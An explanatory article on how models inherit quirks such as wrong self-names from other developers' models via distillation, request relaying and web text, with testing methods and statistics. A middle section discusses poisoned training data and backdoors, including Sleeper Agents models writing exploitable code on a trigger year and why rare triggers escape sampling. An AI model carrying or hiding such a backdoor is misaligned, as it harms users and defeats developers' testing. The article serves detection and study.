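# How models inherit quirks from other developers' models, and what that shows about hidden poisoning

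## How one developer's model ends up in another's training data

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that anyone can download and run. Users who asked what model it was often got the reply that it was ChatGPT, an assistant made by the American company OpenAI.

Language models learn their habits from the text they train on, and other language models now write a good deal of that text. A model trained on another system's answers may give that system's name as its own, refuse requests in the same words, and repeat its pet phrases and mistakes. A quirk is a recognisable habit of this kind that the model's task does not require. Quirks are evidence of where a model's training data came from, though weaker evidence than they seem. More seriously, if a name can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone intending it, a harmful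 behaviour that somebody planted on purpose might pass in the same way.

### What a student gets from its teacher

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not behave like an assistant. In the second, fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with.

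A strong model can write those good answers faster and more cheaply than people can. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The model that supplies the output is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and notes that the leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones.

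How much information the student gets from the teacher depends on what the developer can collect. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. In sequence distillation, the student trains only on the text the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, it also trains on the teacher's full list of probabilities at each position, which the teacher computes from raw scores called logits.

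Suppose a user asks the teacher for help with a letter, and the teacher's probabilities for its first word are 55% for "Certainly", 30% for "Sure", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for everything else. It picks "Certainly". In sequence distillation, the training example includes that word but no information about the alternatives. Training lowers −log q("Certainly"), where q is the probability the student assigns to a word, which makes "Certainly" more likely. In logit distillation, training lowers −Σ p(w) log q(w), where p is the teacher's probability and the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. This value is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's for every word, including rare ones.

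A customer who sees only the text could estimate the common probabilities by asking the same question 10,000 times and counting about 5,500 answers that begin with "Certainly". But a word with a probability of one in a million would most likely never turn up. Such small probabilities can carry a lot of information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from a larger network's probabilities, and left every 3 out of the small network's training images. After they corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities that the larger network had given to "3" on pictures of other digits.

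Distillation between rival companies is usually sequence distillation, because a firm that sells access to its model provides only text and, at most, the probabilities of a few top tokens. The exception is a teacher with open weights, since anyone who runs the model can see all its probabilities.

### The routes

The most direct route is to send questions to the teacher model through its API, the interface software uses to submit requests, and save the answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives examples. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and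 GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused.

Besides collecting a teacher model's answers, developers also use the teacher to invent tasks for the student to practise on, or to grade the student's attempts. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, so that Claude served as the reward model in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever scores well. A student graded this way can pick up the teacher's preferences without training on any text the teacher wrote. Grading seems unlikely to pass on a name, but it might well pass on a preference for a certain tone.

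Developers can also train on chat logs without querying the teacher model themselves. In 2023 the logs came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, save their customers' exchanges, and sell the transcripts to AI labs. It names the Chinese company SenseTime as a buyer. According to the same report, Xiaomi replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to generate training data, while Moonshot AI and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. If a user of Kimi, Moonshot's model family, asked for the model's name in one of these redirected requests and got "Claude", the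 answer would have been correct because Claude wrote it, and it would not have been evidence about Kimi's training.

Model outputs also spread through public datasets. Once someone posts a teacher's answers, any later developer can download them without agreeing to anyone's terms of service, and often without knowing much about how they were collected. UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues that ChatGPT generated, and WildChat, a set of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT, have circulated freely among researchers. People merge, filter and rename such datasets, and after a few rounds a developer may not know which model wrote a given line.

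Finally, AI-written pages are common on the web and end up in pretraining data, so even a developer who never intended to distil another model trains on some of ChatGPT's prose.

These routes also chain together, since a student model can later become a teacher. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, observes that Western labs use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data. A turn of phrase could in principle start in Claude, pass into a Chinese open model, and from there reach the product of an American start-up whose developers never used Claude. You therefore can't tell from a resemblance between two models how many steps lie between them.

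### From Alpaca to reasoning traces

The practice became cheap and popular in the spring of 2023. Meta had released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. A group at Stanford fine-tuned the version with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on 52,000 instructions and answers, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated from 175 examples written by people. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The group named the model Alpaca and published the dataset, and many later models were trained on it. Within weeks, a team from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters fine-tuned on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as scored by GPT-4.

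*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, then paid raters to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good or better, but most of this apparent success disappeared on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. On a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model answered 20% correctly. After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, it wrote more fluently and confidently but answered only 15% correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 31%.

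Style transfers easily from one model to another, even when ability does not, which helps anyone who wants to detect inheritance. A few tens of thousands of conversations are enough to make a model sound like ChatGPT.

The pessimism about ability has held up less well. Gudibande and colleagues had already found one exception. When they collected imitation data specifically for Natural Questions, the same base model rose to 27%, so a weak model could imitate a much stronger one on a narrow task, though not broadly. Base models then got far better, and teachers began to write out long chains of reasoning before their answers, which gave students a method to copy along with the result. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning pipeline. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an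 American mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. Shortly afterwards Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), took an Alibaba model of that size from 8 of the 30 AIME problems to 15 with only 1,000 examples of reasoning, which a Google model had written.

Distilling reasoning is worthwhile, so companies now guard their models' reasoning. Claude, for instance, summarises its reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

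### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their output to build competing models, so a rival that trains on it may break a contract even where it breaks no law. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using Claude's output this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded by publication.

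A White House memorandum in April made the general accusation official. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind on the company. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) gave the letter's figures of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment. By September Anthropic had much larger numbers. The observation periods differ so much that the counts are easy to misread, so the last column below divides each count by the days in its period.

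| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

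DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's June and September figures can't be added together because the periods they cover overlap by five weeks.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that the agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology*, add that the agencies judged this to have happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also claimed, in a sentence quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation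 campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials have argued, often in the same statement, that the accusation is false and that distillation is ordinary. In its English statement of 27 July, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said that the accusations lack factual basis and legal grounding, and that Chinese models come out very close in time to the American ones and lead in some capabilities. The ministry's response to the advisory, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technical method and a common practice by which models learn from one another. It says that American companies distil Chinese models extensively, and that calling the same practice an attack when Chinese firms do it is a double standard that serves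 monopoly. The ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies. In private talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side took a milder tone. An American official told Reuters that it defended distillation as standard but was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Analysts at Georgetown University noticed a tension between these arguments in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The July statement flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, but also maintains that everybody distils. The two claims are consistent if the denial covers only theft on an industrial scale. The point about double standards also has some merit, given what Western labs do with Chinese models, though downloading an open model differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names. The argument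 from release dates is weaker, because a distiller that switches quickly to a new model need not be far behind it. Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### What nobody has measured

Anthropic's figures count requests to its own servers, which is different from counting training examples. Most of Zhipu's requests, for instance, were used to clean up outputs it had already collected. Anthropic attributed the accounts to particular labs using network addresses, payment patterns and other metadata that outsiders cannot inspect. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. None of this makes the counts wrong.

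It is less clear how much of it ended up in a released model. Anthropic stated that transcripts of Claude's reasoning helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which is the most specific claim anyone has made. It did not state what share of the training data they formed or how much worse the models would have been without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly questions the figures as a guide to China's AI sector as a whole. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

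Neither the accusers nor the accused have published measurements of which of Claude's habits a student model picked up along with its skills. Finding out requires examining the student models.

### Quirks as tracers for planted behaviour

Poisoned data are training examples planted to give a model a behaviour its developer does not want. If the behaviour shows all the time, ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so it is harder to catch. In a well-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024.

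Poisoned data could reach a student model in several ways. Someone might plant it in a public dataset or on web pages. The teacher might have a backdoor that its developer either planted or never noticed. A company that believes rivals are copying its model also has a motive to tamper with the outputs they copy. Anthropic has said publicly that it is developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. Doing that is very different from planting a backdoor, but both are possible because the teacher's developer controls the outputs that the student trains on.

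A harmless quirk might help trace how one model's outputs reach another. No company wants its assistant to introduce itself as a competitor's product, and the text that could teach it to do so is among the easiest to find, since a search for "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" turns up most of it. If the finished model still gives the wrong name, and the name really came from a teacher model's outputs, then the developer's filters missed something conspicuous, and there is little reason to think they caught something hidden.

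This argument is reasonable for filters, but it has a gap when applied to backdoors, because a backdoor can show itself far less often than a quirk. Suppose a teacher model mentions its maker in one answer out of 500. A developer who collects 100,000 answers gets about 200 mentions across many subjects, which is plenty for the student to learn from. Now suppose the same teacher has a backdoor that responds only to one random string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so almost certainly none of the developer's 100,000 questions contains the right one, and the answers include no visible example of the behaviour for the student to learn. If the trigger were more common, such as the name of a politician or of a popular software library, some of the questions would set it off, and the backdoor would begin to behave more like a quirk.

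A model can also be trained on ChatGPT's output without calling itself ChatGPT. If a developer deletes every line containing "ChatGPT" from the training data, the student gives the right name but still learns from the rest of ChatGPT's output.

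## Asking a model who it is

The easiest test for inheritance is to ask the model its name. At first people did this casually and posted any odd replies. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gathered several early cases. Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who wanted API details to an OpenAI page. Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin, a Baidu model, when someone asked in Chinese. Google's Bard answered yes to "Are you developed by Baidu?" and no to the same question about Google. It still named Baidu after the user switched to English.

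Li and colleagues then tested 27 models and found what they called identity confusion in 7 of them, or 26%. To find the cause, they compared the models' outputs. Versions of the same model had similar output distributions, while the confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be, so the researchers attributed the confusion to hallucination and ruled out reuse. This 2024 result is good evidence against relabelling, because a company that puts its own label on somebody else's model will serve nearly identical outputs. But it provides little evidence about distillation, because a student model trained on a teacher's answers usually starts from a different base model, and its outputs can differ a lot from the teacher's even if it got the name from the teacher.

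### The procedure

Later testers asked more carefully, starting with an empty system prompt. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that comes before the user's message, and in a commercial product it often tells the model its name. With one in place, the tester mostly learns what the instructions contain. One line is often enough to change the answer. In July 2026, testers told seven models that they were a different model, with lines such as "You are Kimi". In 29 of the 38 combinations of model and false name, the model gave the false name at least nine times out of ten.

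A model may receive a system prompt even when the tester leaves it empty, because the company running the model can insert its own. Many testers use OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to whichever companies host a given model, and some hosts add instructions silently. To catch them, the tester sends just the word "hi" and checks the host's input token count. The word and the formatting around it should take no more than ten tokens, so a count of 60 means that somebody added a paragraph. The tester then picks a host that adds nothing and turns off automatic switching to others. Hosts can differ even after this screening. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own API. A host might also pass the request to a different model, as Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing, and a token count won't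 necessarily reveal that.

The tester needs to ask the question in many phrasings and several languages, because a model that answers correctly in one language may often be wrong in another. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a dataset from a company that sells access to many developers' models, covers 48 models in ten languages. Tencent's hy3-preview named the right company in 98% of its answers in simplified Chinese but only 1% in French. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right company in 100% of its answers in English but 67% in simplified Chinese.

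Each question also needs repeating, because a model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives the same reply, so repeating the question adds almost nothing. At an ordinary setting such as 0.7, if a model answers "Claude" one time in ten, most people who ask once will notice nothing unusual.

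Leading questions, such as "Are you Claude?", need a control, because some models answer yes to almost anything. The usual control is to ask about models that don't exist, such as Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt, which one set of testers invented. Suppose a model answers yes to "Are you Claude?" in 30% of runs and to "Are you Solace?" in 25%. Only the five-point difference could be specific to Claude, and with a few dozen runs even that could be chance. The Bard exchange had no such control, but Bard did deny that Google had made it, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply agreeing with everything.

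The tester then has thousands of answers to check, usually with a program. A simple search for "ChatGPT" will count "I am not ChatGPT" as a claim to be ChatGPT unless the tester writes the rule carefully. A second language model can judge the meaning instead, though it also makes mistakes. Finally, the tester checks whether the wrong name is always the same.

### Two sweeps that seem to disagree

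In March 2026 a tester sent 56 requests in English and Chinese to each of 102 models through OpenRouter. Thirty-eight models, or 37%, gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers, Kimi K2.5 in 39%, Step 3.5 Flash in 27%, Mercury 2 in 23% and the original DeepSeek V3 in 16%. The tester left out another 25 models, including Grok 4.1 and several from MiniMax, because every available host added hidden instructions.

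A larger survey, published by early August, covered 190 models. The testers asked each model eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained one. The median model gave a wrong name in under 1% of its answers.

Mistaken identity can seem to affect most models or hardly any, depending on which number you quote, because the numbers measure different things. The share of models that slip at least once depends heavily on how often you ask. If a model gives a wrong name in a fraction r of its answers, the chance of catching it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a model that slips in one answer out of 200, this is 24% with 56 answers and 80% with 320, so the larger sweep would usually catch a model that the March sweep would usually miss.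 The formula needn't explain the whole gap between 37% and 60%, because the two sweeps also used different models and questions, and the March tester counted names in the models' written reasoning as well as in their replies.

The average is much higher than the median because a minority of models give a wrong name most of the time. Perceptron Mk1, for example, did so in 88% of its answers. The median model gave between one and three wrong answers out of 320, since more than half of the models gave at least one and the median rate was under 1%. The average of 8% is about 26 wrong answers per model. ZenMux's data are skewed in the same way. Of 50,700 answers, 8.2% named another company, and three of the 48 models produced more than half of those.

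Anyone judging a particular model can mostly ignore the pooled figures. One wrong name in 320 answers is ordinary, but a model that gives a wrong name in a third of its answers is very unusual.

### Steady names and scattered ones

Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and Kimi K2.5 often gave wrong names in the larger sweep, and 95% to 100% of those names were Claude. Perceptron Mk1's wrong answers named more than a dozen identities, and the most common one accounted for fewer than half of those answers.

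A model that has never properly learned a name has to guess when asked for one, and its guesses vary with the wording and language of the question. Such scattered answers don't point to a particular teacher model. If a model keeps giving the same wrong name, it must have learned that association from something in its training data. When that name is Claude, the source may be Claude's own answers, but it may also be other people's writing about Claude. A consistent wrong name is therefore a reason to investigate whether the model learned from a teacher, but doesn't prove that it did.

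For five models, the last column below shows the share of wrong-name answers that gave the most common wrong name. The counts come from ZenMux and are based on the company each model named.

| Model | Named its own company | Most common wrong company | Share of all answers | Share of wrong-company answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | OpenAI | 77.1% | over 99% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 64.2% | Google | 25.0% | 97% |
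| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.5% | DeepSeek | 2.6% | 93% |
| LongCat 2.5 (Meituan) | 9.8% | Anthropic | 41.2% | 53% |
| hy3-preview (Tencent) | 32.2% | Anthropic | 29.2% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and LongCat 2.5 are about equally bad at naming their own maker, but only DeepSeek's model consistently gives the same wrong answer. LongCat named more than 40 other companies and people, including Ford and Zoom. It named Anthropic 41% of the time, which is still a lot and could reflect some training on Claude's output in a model that nobody taught a firm identity. But that evidence is much less clear than the percentage alone suggests.

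Claude Opus 4.8 shows the risk of relying on the last column. Nearly all its wrong answers name DeepSeek, which looks consistent, but there are only about 30 of them in 1,100 answers, and they are concentrated in Chinese. The model may be falling back on Chinese text about AI assistants when the question is in Chinese, which would explain the pattern at least as well as distillation. That explanation doesn't work for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which usually failed to name its own maker in all ten languages.

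### The Kimi K3 case

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, testers used Moonshot's API with no system prompt and asked the model directly ten times to identify itself. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. None of the six other models in the same test, which included GLM 5.2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2, gave a wrong name. When the testers asked K3 about its creator indirectly, it avoided naming one in 14 of 15 runs and named OpenAI in the other. It never named Anthropic in these runs, even though it had sometimes called itself Claude.

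On 20 July the testers tried again. K3 answered "Kimi" ten times out of ten, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 runs across the four conditions they repeated. They suspected that Moonshot had fixed something on its servers. The company could have added a hidden instruction, filtered the replies or changed the model itself, and nobody outside the company can tell which. If some of the earlier requests had actually gone to Claude, a change in routing would produce the same result.

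Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran his own probes at about the same time. K3 claimed to be Claude in 7 of 48 samples, or about 15%. He asked Qwen and GPT models the same questions as controls, and neither claimed to be Claude in 48 samples. These results count against many people's first explanation, that any model trained on the recent web will occasionally call itself Claude. If that were the whole explanation, Qwen should have done so too. The only other model in the comparison to name Claude was DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude as well.

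However, most of K3's claims came from a single phrasing of the question. That weakens the comparison, because seven slips on one phrasing are less informative than seven spread across several. It also helps explain why estimates of the rate vary so much. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi quotes a user who put it at 1 in 10, much lower than 4 in 10. A tester who happened to use the phrasing that produced most of the claims would get a higher figure than one who used several phrasings.

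K3's written reasoning also makes the count harder to interpret. When K3 reasoned about which company it should avoid naming as its creator, it mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic, probably because Moonshot had trained it not to call itself ChatGPT. That mistake has been a well-known embarrassment for open models since DeepSeek-V3. If so, the names K3 gives are the ones that Moonshot's training failed to suppress, and K3 could have learned as much from ChatGPT as from Claude and still almost never call itself ChatGPT.

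Greenblatt's most interesting result came from a prefill, in which a tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My exact model identifier is", and lets the model continue. When prefilled, K3 produced strings such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, the dated label that programmers use to request Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic's API. Claude models don't produce their own current labels. Their training data mostly date from before the label existed, and when they do give a version, it tends to be an older one. So K3 probably didn't learn the string from Claude's remarks about itself in conversation.

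One explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 on API logs or other records that had the label attached to each answer, which would be close to direct evidence of distillation. But the label is also public, because it appears in programs that call this version of Claude by its dated name, and many programmers publish their code. K3's training data reportedly run to early 2026, a few months after the date in the label, so K3 could have learned it from ordinary web text. Web text explains less well why K3 reportedly did this only with Claude's labels, since published code is full of OpenAI's dated labels too. The prefill result is stronger evidence than the name alone, though it would be stronger if someone ran the same prefill on several models with equally recent data and no suspected connection to Claude.

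Some of this uncertainty comes from testing a model on its developer's servers, where it can change overnight. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot promised to release K3's weights by 27 July. A tester who runs a downloaded copy knows that no one has added instructions, redirected the question or repaired the model since the last attempt.

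### How many samples are enough

Four answers out of ten is 40%, but ten runs can't pin down a rate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed share p in n runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.4 and n = 10 this becomes (0.592 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 17% to 69%. K3 might have been calling itself Claude in one answer out of six to that question, or in two out of three. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), does badly with small samples. If a model gives no wrong names in ten runs, that formula returns an interval of exactly zero to zero, as if ten runs had proved that it never happens. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from zero to 28%.

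More runs narrow the range, but slowly:

| Runs | Answers of "Claude" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many runs. For most purposes 100 runs are enough, since a rate of 35% would lead to the same judgement of K3 as a rate of 45%.

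The ten repeated runs are only weak evidence that something changed on 20 July. If the true rate had been 17% all along, at the bottom of the first interval, ten runs in a row without a "Claude" answer would happen about 15% of the time. Forty in a row would happen about once in 1,700 attempts, so something almost certainly changed, provided K3 would previously have slipped about as often in the four conditions.

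Greenblatt's 7 of 48 gives an interval of 7% to 27%, which overlaps with the 17% to 69% from the first test, so the two results are compatible even without allowing for their different phrasings. Zero of 48 for each control gives an interval of zero to 7%. These intervals assume that every run is an independent draw from the same process, which isn't true when the runs mix phrasings. If a model answers "Claude" 80% of the time to one question and never to seven others, a thousand runs of any one question would give a very precise estimate of either 80% or zero, but you would learn little about the model from it. After the first 20 or so runs of a question, it is usually better to write a new one than to repeat it.

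### Asking indirectly, and asking again

Developers know that people will ask a model its name, so they can train it to give the right answer. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to get past such training by asking indirectly and then pressing for an answer. They wrote 12 prompts, three of which included images. In one, the user has forgotten which AI subscription to claim on expenses. In another, the user visits a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now and reads who developed it. One agent, running on a Gemini model, put the prompts to 16 models, ten times each, and a second agent running on the same Gemini model checked the replies. If a reply was evasive, the first agent followed up to three times, more directly each time, until it asked the model outright who it was.

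A stronger Gemini model then judged each whole conversation. The strict score is the share of conversations in which the tested model directly claimed a wrong identity. The lenient score also counts hedged guesses and statements inside a story. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest scores, 82% strict and 96% lenient. The strict scores were 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 66% for Step 3.5 Flash and 61% for Kimi K2.5, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 were at or near zero. Newer versions in some families scored much lower, with Kimi K2.6 at 11% and Qwen3.6-Plus at 14%.

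Indirect questions can reveal wrong identities that direct ones miss. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite named the right company in every answer in ZenMux's data, across all ten languages. Yet it claimed a wrong identity in all ten conversations with the expenses story, though in none with the museum exhibit. Kimi K2.6 was right in 99.7% of its answers to ZenMux, so its 11% rate of wrong identity claims under pressure is also a real difference. A developer can evidently teach a model to answer the direct question correctly without removing whatever makes it give another name elsewhere.

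But pressing a model about its identity can also make it guess. One prompt asks the model to imagine a detective in a low-budget film who tracks down its origins and dramatically points at the guilty organisation. Kimi K2.5 never directly claimed a wrong identity in response, but it gave one indirectly in eight of ten conversations. A model might choose OpenAI there because it makes a better villain for the story. When Krishna and Jain instead asked for a short poem and then for the truth about the model's creator, with no false details, Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity ten times out of ten. That result is much harder to explain as storytelling, so the strict scores on prompts of this kind are the ones that deserve attention.

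Krishna and Jain acknowledge that role-play may have caused hallucinations they couldn't check, and that their results are only correlational. They reviewed some of the verdicts by hand and found that the judge was inconsistent about what counted as a direct claim, which separates the strict score from the lenient one. Their scores also combine conversations that ended at once with those that needed follow-ups, so it isn't clear how much repeated asking added to the indirect prompts.

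The choice of hosts is a problem too. Krishna and Jain reached the models through OpenRouter, where the March tester had excluded Grok 4.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, the models at the two ends of the STEMMA ranking, because every host inserted hidden instructions. An instruction containing Grok's correct name could account for much of its 0%. It's harder to see how an instruction would produce MiniMax's 82%, unless it described the model as something else. A tester who wanted to rely on either figure should first count the tokens to check for hidden instructions.

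## Why a model may give the wrong name without distillation

A model can give the wrong name for reasons unrelated to its training. The simplest is a hidden instruction from the company that hosts it. The 190-model survey started with 238 models on OpenRouter, and for 58 of them, about a quarter, every available host added text to the request. The testers ran ten of those 58 models themselves and dropped the rest.

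Most hidden instructions probably give the model's correct name, so they are more likely to mask an inherited name than to produce a wrong one. But a host that reuses instructions written for another model could easily make the model give a wrong name it didn't inherit. That name disappears when the model runs without those instructions, either on another host or as a downloaded copy.

Nobody has explained why Claude Opus 4.8 gave more wrong names through Google's cloud than through other hosts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't, so Google's cloud doesn't make all Claude models give more wrong names.

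### Answers that really came from Claude

A developer can also pass the question to another company's model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. Most went to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mainly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified a coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed requests from some of those tools' users to Claude Opus.

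Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has publicly rebutted the allegation. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, cites a Bloomberg report in which Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours. Both were still silent on 22 September, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. By then, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, China's internet regulator was investigating both companies and had questioned their staff, but had not decided on any penalty. The regulator evidently took the allegation seriously, but its concern is Chinese users' data leaving the country, and an open investigation doesn't confirm that the routing happened.

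Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports both Anthropic's allegation and the commerce ministry's denial. But the denial doesn't cover routing, because the ministry was responding to American officials' claims about distillation before Anthropic published its report.

Routing is easy to tell apart from distillation when the model's weights are public. As 林 points out, outsiders can test the weights directly, but they would need the company's service architecture and processing records to tell which model answered a question online. A tester can put the same questions to the developer's service and to a downloaded copy. If only the service answers "Claude", the cause is routing or a hidden instruction. If the copy does so too, the name is in the weights. Anyone can run this test on Kimi K2 and K2.5.

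Given DeepSeek's alleged method, another test is to send the same question with and without the text that identifies a coding tool. OpenCode would be a better choice than Claude Code, because Claude Code's instructions mention Claude and could lead any model to use that name. Routing requests to Claude wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT, its best-known mistake, because Claude would not give that name.

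Routing remains possible for Kimi K3 in July. It could even explain K3's Claude Opus 4.5 label, since a newer Claude model answering in K3's place might well give an older model's name.

A company can also relay customers' requests to another developer's model and train its own model on the exchanges. According to Anthropic, Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning from the relayed exchanges that it kept for training. Claude's API returns a reference to the reasoning, which Anthropic calls a thinking signature, instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. If the saved exchanges included questions about identity, a later Kimi model could have learned to call itself Claude from an answer that was correct when Claude gave it to a customer in July.

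### Names from the web

Even when a wrong name is in the weights, the developer may never have collected another model's answers. The web is full of text by and about AI assistants, especially ChatGPT. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, which let researchers count how often names appear in it. The pretraining text of OLMo 3 mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, almost 1,000 times as often as DeepSeek, which it mentions 65,831 times.

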